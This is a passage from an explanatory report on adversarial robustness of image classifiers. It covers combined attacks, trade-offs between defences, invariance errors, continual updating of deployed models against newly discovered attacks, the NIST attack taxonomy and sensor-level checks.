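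So no single ball can cover every picture a person would accept without also including some they would reject. This doesn't prove that a complete list must be long, since a defender could cover every change in the table with three entries: the two balls and the set of all small shifts.

### Combining attacks

The list grows quickly if the attacker applies one alteration after another. The nineteen attacks in the 2023 edition of ImageNet-UA make 19 × 19 = 361 ordered pairs and 19 × 19 × 19 = 6,859 ordered triples, allowing repeats. The order can matter. For example, a bright patch stays bright if the attacker adds it after darkening the photograph, but gets darker if they add it before.

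These numbers make the problem look harder than it is. Nineteen of the pairs use the same attack twice, which sometimes produces nothing new. Two rotations in a row, for example, make another rotation. After three strong alterations, a person may no longer recognise the object, in which case the image is not an adversarial example. All the combinations can also be described at once, as "up to three of these attacks in any order", and one larger set could contain them. The number of combinations is therefore weak evidence that no finite list covers the possible attacks, although it does explain why a developer can't train on every combination separately.

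Laidlaw and Feizi's combined attack did far more damage than recolouring or small pixel changes alone. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, let the attacker combine two attacks, using a fraction β of the first's permitted strength and 1 − β of the second's. With β at one half, for example, the attacker can rotate an image by up to 15 degrees instead of 30 and change pixels by up to half the usual limit. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on whichever of the two attacks was more harmful for each image, then measured accuracy against an attacker who picks one attack per image and against one who can mix them.

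| Dataset and attacks | Attacker picks one | Attacker can mix |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity with rotation and translation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity with rotation and translation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity with L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

The drop in the last row is small because neural networks respond roughly linearly to small pixel changes, and mixing such changes doesn't help an attacker against a linear classifier. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, one permitted change lowers the score by 3, and another lowers it by 5. Combining a fraction β of the first change with 1 − β of the second lowers the score by 3β + 5(1 − β), which is never more than 5. Rotation moves pixels instead of adding to their values, so this argument doesn't apply to it. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for some linear classifiers, mixing rotation with pixel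 changes is strictly stronger than choosing between them. A network can therefore train on every attack in a list and still be much weaker against a mixture of them.

### What covering more attacks can cost

Even if a defender had a complete list, training on every attack would take more computation and might also lower accuracy. With Tramèr and Boneh's method, the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of attacks. They prove that accuracy must fall in an artificial task with two classes.

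The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier sees d + 1 numbers, called features:

x₀ = y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise

x₁, …, x_d are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d

With p₀ = 0.95, α = 2 and d = 10,000, η is 0.02. The feature x₀ gives the right label 95% of the time. Each of the other features is nearly pure noise, but their sum averages 200 for one class and −200 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time.

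One attacker has an L-infinity limit of 2η, so it can change every feature by up to 0.04. This is enough to shift all the weak features to the averages of the opposite class, but far too little to change the sign of x₀. Another attacker has an L1 limit of 2, so its changes can total at most 2. It can reverse x₀ by using the whole limit on that feature, but changes this small make little difference to the sum of 10,000 features. A classifier that uses only x₀ therefore resists the L-infinity attacker but fails almost completely against the L1 attacker, and the reverse is true of a classifier that uses only the sum.

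No classifier can resist both the L-infinity attack and the L1 attack. After the L-infinity attack on an example of class +1, x₀ looks like class +1 and the other features look like class −1. After the L1 attack on an example of class −1, the features have exactly the same distribution as in the first case. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases, but their correct labels are opposite.

Let a be the probability that a classifier answers +1 when x₀ looks positive and the rest look negative, and b the probability that it answers +1 in the reverse case. Then

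accuracy under the L-infinity attack = ½(1 + a − b)

accuracy under the L1 attack = ½(1 + b − a)

The two accuracies add up to 100%, so their average is 50% for every possible classifier, the same as for one that always answers +1. Stronger attacks within the same limits could only lower this average.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L-infinity changes and small rotations and shifts, using a slightly different version of x₀. They model a shift of up to three pixels in each direction as moving x₀ to one of 49 positions, where it can be hard to distinguish from the weak features. For α = 2 and at least 200 weak features, they find one classifier with an error rate below 10% under the L-infinity attack and another that achieves this under the shifts. They estimate numerically that any single classifier has an average error rate of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks.

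The trade-off was much smaller on real images. On CIFAR-10, networks trained for a single attack had 71.0% accuracy under L-infinity changes and 66.2% under L1 changes. Without a trade-off, one network could have kept 66.2% accuracy against an attacker who chooses the worse attack for each image, but the network trained on both kept 61.1%. For L-infinity changes and rotations on MNIST, accuracy would have been 91.4% without a trade-off and was actually 83.8%. When Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks on L1, L2 and L-infinity changes together, accuracy fell to about half, partly because the training caused gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) suggests that some of their figures might fall further if the attacks restarted from random points, although Tramèr and Boneh report using 20 restarts on CIFAR-10.

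They warn that their artificial task is much simpler than real data. In CIFAR-10, for example, a rotated picture has black pixels where its corners used to be, so a defender could send pictures with black corners to a network trained on rotations and all others to a network trained on pixel changes. Against attackers who each use one of the two methods, this would lose no accuracy on average. The artificial task has no such clue. The CIFAR-10 networks trained on both attacks reached 100% accuracy on their training data, so their difficulty was with new images, and more data might reduce it.

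### When the ball contains another class

Resisting a larger set of changes can also be a mistake, because some of those changes can alter a picture's correct label. The L-infinity ball large enough to turn every picture grey is an extreme case, but a much smaller ball can also contain pictures whose correct label has changed. When a model keeps its old label for such a picture, Tramèr and colleagues call the picture an invariance adversarial example. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and overly robust models still label it 3.

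For an image x, let ε*(x) be the distance to the nearest image that a person would put in another class. If the distance measure doesn't match human judgement around x, some images of the same class as x are farther away than ε*(x), and a model that is robust only up to ε*(x) may get them wrong. Extending the robustness beyond ε*(x) makes the model mislabel the nearest image from the other class, so no radius rules out both errors.

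Tramèr and colleagues tested whether limited changes to MNIST digits could change how people label them. For each of 100 digits, a program found a similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Then 40 people labeled the results. With an L-infinity limit of 0.4, at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

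Other researchers had trained a model and proved that it would give the original label to at least 87% of test images under any change up to the same limit of 0.4. It gave the original label to 96% of the program's 100 images, but it agreed with the evaluators on only 63% of those images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it only guarantees that the model keeps the original label, which is wrong if the changed picture shows a different digit.

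Defences made this kind of error more common. On the images that people relabelled at a limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with them 33% of the time, and a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD never did. These percentages come from only about 20 images, but the same pattern appeared when Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at different limits. Networks trained with larger limits agreed with people less often, and even those trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones.

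Ordinary tests on MNIST don't reveal the problem. The digits are centred and cleaned up, so the dataset may contain no ambiguous shapes between a 3 and a 5, and a model can then ignore large changes without losing test accuracy. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained to ignore large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

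The evidence for photographs is more limited. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, using a change of L2 size 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. They also point to CIFAR-10 defences that aimed to resist changes of 32 steps out of 255, although other researchers had shown that changes this large can turn one class into another. This kind of error is probably less common at the usual limit of 8 steps.

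The choice of radius causes this trade-off only because the ball has the wrong shape. If a set contained only images that keep their original class, a model could resist every change in it without making any invariance errors, but again, nobody can write down that set.

### Difficult to list is not impossible to resist

Dai and colleagues write in *Position* that a single model seems unlikely to achieve reasonable robustness against all current and future attack types. They may be right, but this doesn't follow from the difficulty of listing the types. Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task has only two attack types, and defence is still impossible. Conversely, nobody could list every version of a small patch, but if the defender knows where the patch will be, a model that ignores that area resists them all.

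Human vision offers some evidence that broad robustness is possible. People recognise a stop sign when it is tilted, faded, in shadow or covered in stickers, without practising on each kind of change. The evidence is partly circular, because researchers define an adversarial example by what people would answer, so people are right by definition. Gilmer and colleagues add that camouflage, disguises, smoke and mirrors can fool people, and that small image changes may fool them when they have little time to look. Nobody has attacked human vision as thoroughly as PGD attacks a network, because nobody can calculate gradients through a human brain. Even so, people give stable answers over a far wider range of changes than current defences can handle.

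A guarantee over a broad set would also make a list unnecessary, which is the idea behind perceptual adversarial training. Dai and colleagues state the reason formally in their 2022 paper. If every image in an attack space T is also in a larger space S, the worst loss over T can't be greater than the worst loss over S:

L_T ≤ L_S whenever T(x) is contained in S(x) for every x

Under one definition, an attack is unforeseen only if its set of possible changes is strictly larger than the set the defender prepared for. A new kind of alteration inside the prepared set is not unforeseen, even if the designers never imagined it. For example, a CIFAR-10 certificate for an L2 radius of 1.74 would cover every L-infinity change of up to 8/255. The defender must then find a set that is broad enough and a model that performs well over all of it. Nobody has yet done this for the changes people would accept.

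*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) proves that a learner can sometimes become robust without knowing the attack space. In one version of the problem, an attacker repeatedly tries to fool a model in use. After each successful attack, the learner sees the altered input and its correct label, then updates the model. The paper proves an upper bound on the number of successful attacks without assuming anything about the kinds of change the attacker can make.

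For example, suppose the defender has a million candidate classifiers, at least one of which classifies every image correctly, altered or not. The defended model gives the majority answer of the remaining candidates. Whenever an attack succeeds, the majority was wrong, so the defender can discard at least half of the remaining candidates. After at most 19 successful attacks, only one candidate is left, and it is always right. This limit holds even if the attacker invents a new attack type every time.

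This guarantee is very weak for a neural network. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. No computer could take a vote among that many candidates, and the same argument allows up to 32 million successful attacks. The argument also requires one candidate to be perfectly robust, but none could be in Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task. Montasser and colleagues say their methods may not be easy to implement yet.

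They also consider a learner that trains with a perfect attack program, which either finds an altered image that fools the current model or confirms that none exists. The learner doesn't need a description of the attack space, but someone still has to build one into the program, and a perfect program is generally impractical even for simple spaces. If the program is imperfect, as PGD is, their guarantee covers only future attacks by the same program, provided that it doesn't adapt.

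A model that can decline to answer needs even less information about attacks. Montasser and colleagues describe a 2020 result by Goldwasser and colleagues that allows arbitrary test inputs. The learner receives labelled training examples and the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs, then produces a classifier that makes few errors on the batch and rarely refuses ordinary inputs. However, it may refuse most adversarial inputs. A content filter could send refused inputs to a human reviewer, but a car's vision system has to keep working while the car is moving.

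## Updating a deployed model as new attacks appear

A developer who can't list every attack in advance can still plan for new ones. Software companies routinely release a program, learn about security holes and send out patches. In *Position*, Dai and colleagues argue for a similar approach to defending against adversarial examples. In the usual game between attacker and defender, a defender who loses can only start again with a different defence. Dai and colleagues want every defence to include a method for updating the deployed model, and researchers to judge it partly by how quickly the model recovers.

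### Two tolerances and a deadline

They call this goal continual adaptive robustness. The defender starts with a set of known attacks, and the set grows as people discover more. K(t) is the set the defender knows at time t. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, measure the model h in use at that time by

L(h, t) = average over (x, y) of [ max over P in K(t) of ℓ(h(P(x, y, h)), y) ]

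where P(x, y, h) is the altered image that attack P makes from x to fool h. As with union accuracy, the most harmful known attack counts for each image.

The developer sets a strict limit on this loss (δ_known), a looser limit (δ_unknown), and a grace period (Δt). The strict limit normally applies, but when the defender learns of a new attack, the looser limit applies until the grace period ends. The 2024 version also limits the error rate on unaltered images at all times.

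Suppose a company sets the limits at error rates of 50% and 80% and allows itself 24 hours to update its deployed model, which was trained against small L2 changes. On Monday morning, a research group publishes an attack that warps images. From that moment, the model must classify at least 20% of images correctly when the attacker can choose between L2 changes and warping. By Tuesday morning, it must classify at least 50% correctly. If somebody publishes another attack on Tuesday morning, the company gets another day under the looser limit. If new attacks arrive every day, the strict limit never applies, so the definition is only useful if the company can update the model faster than people discover new attacks.

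Retraining from scratch on every known attack is simple, but it takes a long time and so needs a long grace period. A company could instead deploy one model meant to resist unforeseen attacks and never update it. That requires no time for retraining, but the company would have to accept very high error rates, since the best worst-case score in *MultiRobustBench* was 3.30 out of 100.

Who discovers an attack also matters. In *Position*, the attacker and the defender each have a set of known attacks. A published paper adds to both sets, while a discovery by the company's security team adds only to the defender's. While an attacker keeps a new method secret, it is only in the attacker's set, and the looser limit applies. The 2025 formula is more lenient because K(t) contains only attacks the defender knows about, so a model can meet that standard and still fail completely against a secret attack.

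### Learning from attacked images alone

A defender who knows how an attack works can use adversarial training against it. Companies often know much less. A content filter may receive pictures altered by an unfamiliar, undescribed method. Dai and colleagues call the ability to recover in this situation adversarial resilience. The limits and the grace period are the same, but the defender can learn only from the attacked inputs.

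The filter's operator has neither the correct label for an attacked picture nor the original version of it, and existing defences usually need at least one of them. Staff could label some suspicious pictures by hand, but a detector would have to find those pictures first, and the attacker could try to fool the detector too. Staff could also try to reconstruct the originals with a generative model, but the attacker could try to fool that model as well. Adversarial training also tends to need many examples, but to recover quickly the filter has to learn from a few.

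An attacker who knows that the filter learns from incoming pictures can also send pictures chosen to make it worse, which is called poisoning. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that poisoning works against test-time adaptation, a family of methods that adjust a model using the unlabelled inputs it receives. According to *SHIELD* (2025), a paper on defending against a series of attacks, defences of this type adapt to new attacks but neglect earlier ones. A model could also lose robustness when nobody is attacking it, if months of updates on ordinary images undo its original adversarial training.

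In their limit on the number of successful attacks, Montasser and colleagues avoid the labelling problem by assuming that the learner sees the correct label after each one. In practice, somebody would have to notice the mistake and supply the label. Dai and colleagues recommend that researchers work on continual adaptive robustness for now, because it removes the labelling and poisoning problems.

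### Why learning a new attack can weaken an old defence

Once the defender knows how a new attack works, the response that takes the least computation is fine-tuning, which means training the deployed model a little longer on examples of that attack. But this changes the same parameters that protected the model against earlier attacks. Neural networks often get worse at old tasks when they are trained on new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

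Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues look for a way to limit the loss by studying the model's logits, the raw scores it gives each label. For an image x, let d₁(x) be the farthest that one attack can move the logits from their values on the unaltered image, and let d₂(x) be the same for a second attack. If L₁ and L₂ are the model's average losses under the two attacks, and L₁ is the larger, then with high probability

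L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ · [ average over n sample images of (d₁(x) + d₂(x)) ] + D

M₁ is an upper bound on how fast the loss can change as the logits change. D accounts for the error from measuring the average on a sample. With 10,000 images, 95% confidence and a loss between 0 and 1, D is about 0.014.

The proof takes the most harmful version of x that each attack can produce. The logits of these two images lie within d₁ and d₂ of the logits of x, so they are at most d₁ + d₂ apart, and the losses differ by at most M₁ times that distance. If one attack can move the logits by up to 0.2 and the other by up to 0.3, and M₁ is 1, the losses on that image differ by at most 0.5. Unlike Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal's 2022 theorem, this one doesn't require one attack space to contain the other, so it also applies to L2 changes and warping, where neither space contains the other.

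The result suggests training the model so that attacks barely move its logits. The researchers add a penalty to the training loss:

L(h, t) + λ · average over x of [ max over x′ in T(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ ]

T(x) is the attack space in use at that point in training, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. This is called adversarial L2 regularisation, where "L2" refers to distance between logits, not pixels. To save time, the maximum is estimated with a single gradient step.

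The theorem is a limited guide to fine-tuning because it compares two attacks on one model, not a model before and after an update. The researchers leave that extension for later work. The theorem also assumes a loss that changes gradually with the logits, whereas accuracy jumps when the top label changes. Before a new attack appears, the defender can reduce only the part of the bound that comes from known attacks. A model whose logits are steady under L2 changes may also be steadier under warping, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

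### Four attacks in sequence

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 with a series of four attacks: L2 changes with a radius of 0.5, StAdv's smooth warping, L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, and recolouring. They trained the first model on L2 changes alone, for 100 passes through the training data. The table shows how well this model resisted all four attacks before any update.

| First model | Clean | L2 | StAdv | L-infinity | Recolouring | Union |
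|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 training | 91.17% | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% | 1.24% |
| L2 training with the penalty | 89.43% | 69.84% | 48.23% | 34.00% | 65.46% | 31.27% |

Neither model was trained on StAdv. The model without the penalty would have been almost useless against StAdv when it appeared, while the model with the penalty still classified nearly half of the warped images correctly. The penalty reduced clean accuracy by 1.74 percentage points and roughly doubled the training time, from 8.68 to 17.17 hours.

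These gains may be somewhat overstated. The researchers used AutoAttack for the L2 and L-infinity tests, but only a 20-step search for StAdv and recolouring. A more thorough search or an adaptive attack might find more failures.

They then updated the models with ten more passes through the data for each new attack. The penalty greatly reduced the loss of accuracy on earlier attacks but didn't prevent it. Fine-tuning the ordinary model on StAdv alone raised its StAdv accuracy to 54.50% but cut its L2 accuracy from 69.70% to 45.45%. With the penalty, L2 accuracy fell only from 69.84% to 62.22%. When L-infinity attacks came next, fine-tuning the ordinary model on those alone cut its StAdv accuracy from 54.50% to 11.17%. With the penalty, it fell from 61.50% to 47.33%. After the last update, union accuracy was 2.49% without the penalty and 19.20% with it.

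The defender can also keep training the model on earlier attacks, which researchers call replay. This is easier here than in many other kinds of continual learning, because a defender who knows how an old attack works can always generate new examples of it. One form of replay uses Tramèr and Boneh's method of training on the most harmful known attack for each image. Another form, which Croce and Hein published in 2022, needs less computation. It uses one attack for each small batch of images and picks it with a probability proportional to the model's recent error under that attack. If the errors under three attacks are 30%, 40% and 60%, the method picks them about 23%, 31% and 46% of the time.

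The next table compares the final models. The last column adds up the first training and all three updates, except for the two models trained from scratch, where it covers a single run on all four attacks.

| Training method | Mean accuracy | Union accuracy | Hours for last update | Hours in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on newest attack only | 42.26% | 2.49% | 3.11 | 16.14 |
| Fine-tuning on sampled attacks | 54.41% | 29.44% | 2.34 | 15.69 |
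| Fine-tuning on sampled attacks, with the penalty | 58.85% | 34.92% | 3.35 | 26.86 |
| Fine-tuning on worst known attack | 57.71% | 36.02% | 8.45 | 26.75 |
| From scratch on random attacks | 54.27% | 30.76% | 13.15 | 13.15 |
| From scratch on worst known attack | 54.18% | 37.44% | 61.09 | 61.09 |

The researchers propose sampled fine-tuning with the penalty. Its union accuracy is 2.52 points lower than that of the best model trained from scratch, but a company that already had the previous model could produce the new one in 3.35 hours instead of 61.09. The exact saving is uncertain because the paper's appendix gives 55.54 hours for the same run from scratch, and 11.15 hours instead of 17.17 for the first training with the penalty.

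Fine-tuning on the worst known attack, without the penalty, had slightly higher union accuracy and took almost the same total time. The proposed method's main advantage is therefore faster individual updates. Finding the worst attack requires running every known attack, so updates with worst-attack fine-tuning took 4.00, 5.62 and 8.45 hours as the list grew. The proposed method's updates took 3.47, 2.87 and 3.35 hours, and the gap would probably widen with a longer list.

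### When the order or the data changes

The researchers repeated the experiment on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and on CIFAR-100. They also introduced the attacks in a different order, starting with L-infinity, followed by StAdv, recolouring and L2. These are the union accuracies after all four attacks.

| Dataset and first attack | Sampled attacks | Sampled, with the penalty | Worst known attack | Worst attack, from scratch |
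|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 29.44% | 34.92% | 36.02% | 37.44% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 37.23% | 38.24% | 41.48% | 37.44% |
| ImageNette, L2 | 36.31% | 42.62% | 41.40% | 55.31% |
| ImageNette, L-infinity | 50.55% | 51.95% | 54.19% | 55.31% |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | 10.57% | 8.11% | 14.55% | 18.74% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 15.83% | 15.96% | 18.61% | 19.15% |

Retraining from scratch gave the best result on ImageNette and CIFAR-100 in both attack orders. On CIFAR-100, when the series began with L2, the penalty made the updated model worse. The researchers think this is because resisting several attacks is already very hard on that dataset. But retraining was far slower. In the series that began with L2, it took 14.60 hours on ImageNette and 101.43 hours on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.53 and 3.42 hours for the last update with the penalty.

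Every updating method did better when the series began with L-infinity changes. With the penalty, final union accuracy on ImageNette was 51.95% instead of 42.62%. The later attacks also came in a different order, so the first attack may not explain the whole difference. A company can choose which attack to train on first, but not the order in which other people discover new ones. Dai and colleagues had warned in *Position* that a test with one fixed order could favour some methods unfairly.

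The 2025 study also tested the penalty on a wider range of attacks, using 12 types on ImageNette. In each of 144 pairs, the model trained on one attack and then learned a second, which was sometimes a stronger version of the first. Using the penalty during fine-tuning raised union accuracy for most pairs, by as much as 8.66 points when StAdv came first and Kaleidoscope second, but it often lowered clean accuracy. The study also tried penalising the effect of random noise on the logits, which takes less computation. This helped in initial training but hurt many of the updated models.

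An update can help only after the defender learns of an attack, so the researchers also measured the models' accuracy before any update. They trained CIFAR-10 models on one attack and tested them on 12. The best model, trained on L-infinity changes with a random-noise penalty, had an average accuracy of 51.63% but a union accuracy of 8.36%. L-infinity training without a penalty gave a union accuracy of 1.31%. If an attacker had all 12 attacks on the first day, a company using the best model would have to set δ_unknown above 91% to claim success.

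Four attacks is also a short series for a model that may stay in use for years. *SHIELD* similarly criticises AIR, which it describes as the first framework for defending against a series of attacks, for being tested on only two or three tasks. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) tries to reduce interference between attacks by combining specialised parts of a model, called experts. It reports leading results on several series of attacks, but says forgetting and large differences between attacks still make it hard to adapt.

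### An official catalogue of attacks

A company needs to hear about new attacks before it can update its models against them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary guide that classifies attacks on machine learning, including altered inputs, tampering with training data, and theft of information. NIST issued the guide on 4 January 2024 and a revised edition on 24 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on adversarial machine learning threats*.

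The revised edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives each class of attack an identifying number. For systems that classify or predict, its index lists evasion (attacks on a trained model's inputs) and black-box evasion. The guide sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, so warping, recolouring, rotation and printed patches have no entries of their own. An entirely new way of altering images could also fall under an existing entry.

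These broad categories can help an organisation check whether it has overlooked a whole class of threat. To fine-tune a model, an engineer needs a more specific description of the attack space and a way to search it, and would usually have to look for these in research papers. The editions were also almost 15 months apart, while the last update in the CIFAR-10 experiment took a few hours.

Vassilev and colleagues describe effective attacks on machine learning as "wide, rapidly evolving", and say that their guide's terms and definitions are a starting point and not meant to be exhaustive. The guide also describes the limitations of widely used defences, so that organisations don't rely on them too heavily, and has sections on theoretical limits to robustness and on trade-offs between robustness and other goals.

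### Secret attacks and published ones

Unless researchers find a new attack first, someone has to suffer it before the defender can respond. This matters more when a single failure does more harm. Dai and colleagues cite social media filters and face authentication as systems that need quick updates. If a filter lets some harmful posts through for a day, the company can remove them and retrain the model. A thief may need to get past face authentication only once, and updating the model afterward can't undo the theft.

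A careful attacker also has good reason to keep a new method secret. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues acknowledge that a company would then need a monitoring system that detects the attack and reconstructs it well enough to train on, which they suggest as future work. Such a system would face the difficulties of adversarial resilience, and attacks whose altered images look normal would be the hardest to detect.

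Publishing an attack solves that problem, but attackers can read the paper too. On the day StAdv appeared, anyone could have used it to reduce the ordinary L2-trained model's accuracy to about 2%. Researchers can reduce the danger by telling affected developers privately before they publish. But this protects only the developers they contact, and only if those developers update every copy of the model in time. Keeping the attack secret is also risky, because somebody else may discover it and users would go on trusting a vulnerable model.

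The training times in these experiments exclude much of the work of updating a deployed model. After fine-tuning, a company has to check that the model still handles ordinary images and earlier attacks, then install it wherever people use it. A web service can replace the model on its own servers, but a carmaker may have to update vehicles already on the road. Training would also take longer with larger images and models.

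Even a quick update may fail because the attacker can adapt to the new model, as happened with the lens scratches in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*. The CIFAR-10 experiments account for this by running each attack against the updated model. The best union accuracy in those experiments was 41.48%, with four attacks the defender knew completely. No method would have met a company's requirement of an error rate below 50%, however long the grace period.

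### Checks outside the model

A developer can also try to limit the damage when the model is wrong. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attack's impact can depend on weaknesses in the surrounding system as well as in the model. Strengths in the surrounding system can also reduce that impact. Ismail mentions a self-driving car's ability to brake for crossing traffic. This helps whether the attacker altered a stop sign with stickers, shadows or something new. Because nobody has to identify the attack first, it could also reduce the harm from an attack that is still secret or one for which the update isn't ready.

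An independent check helps only if the attacker can't easily fool it too. Ishizue and colleagues fooled a camera and an infrared sensor together, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues' repeating patterns worked even on a system that included LiDAR. Two neural networks that process the same image are probably a weaker check than two different sensors, since adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

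The developer also has to decide what happens when the sensors disagree. If a car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both sensors to hide an obstacle but only one to stop the car. Requiring both sensors to report an obstacle before the car brakes makes false stops harder to cause but real obstacles easier to hide. A car can reduce the risk from both errors by slowing down when its sensors disagree, though an attacker could then cause disagreement to hold up traffic. Doubtful cases are easier for content filters, which can hold a picture until a person has looked at it.
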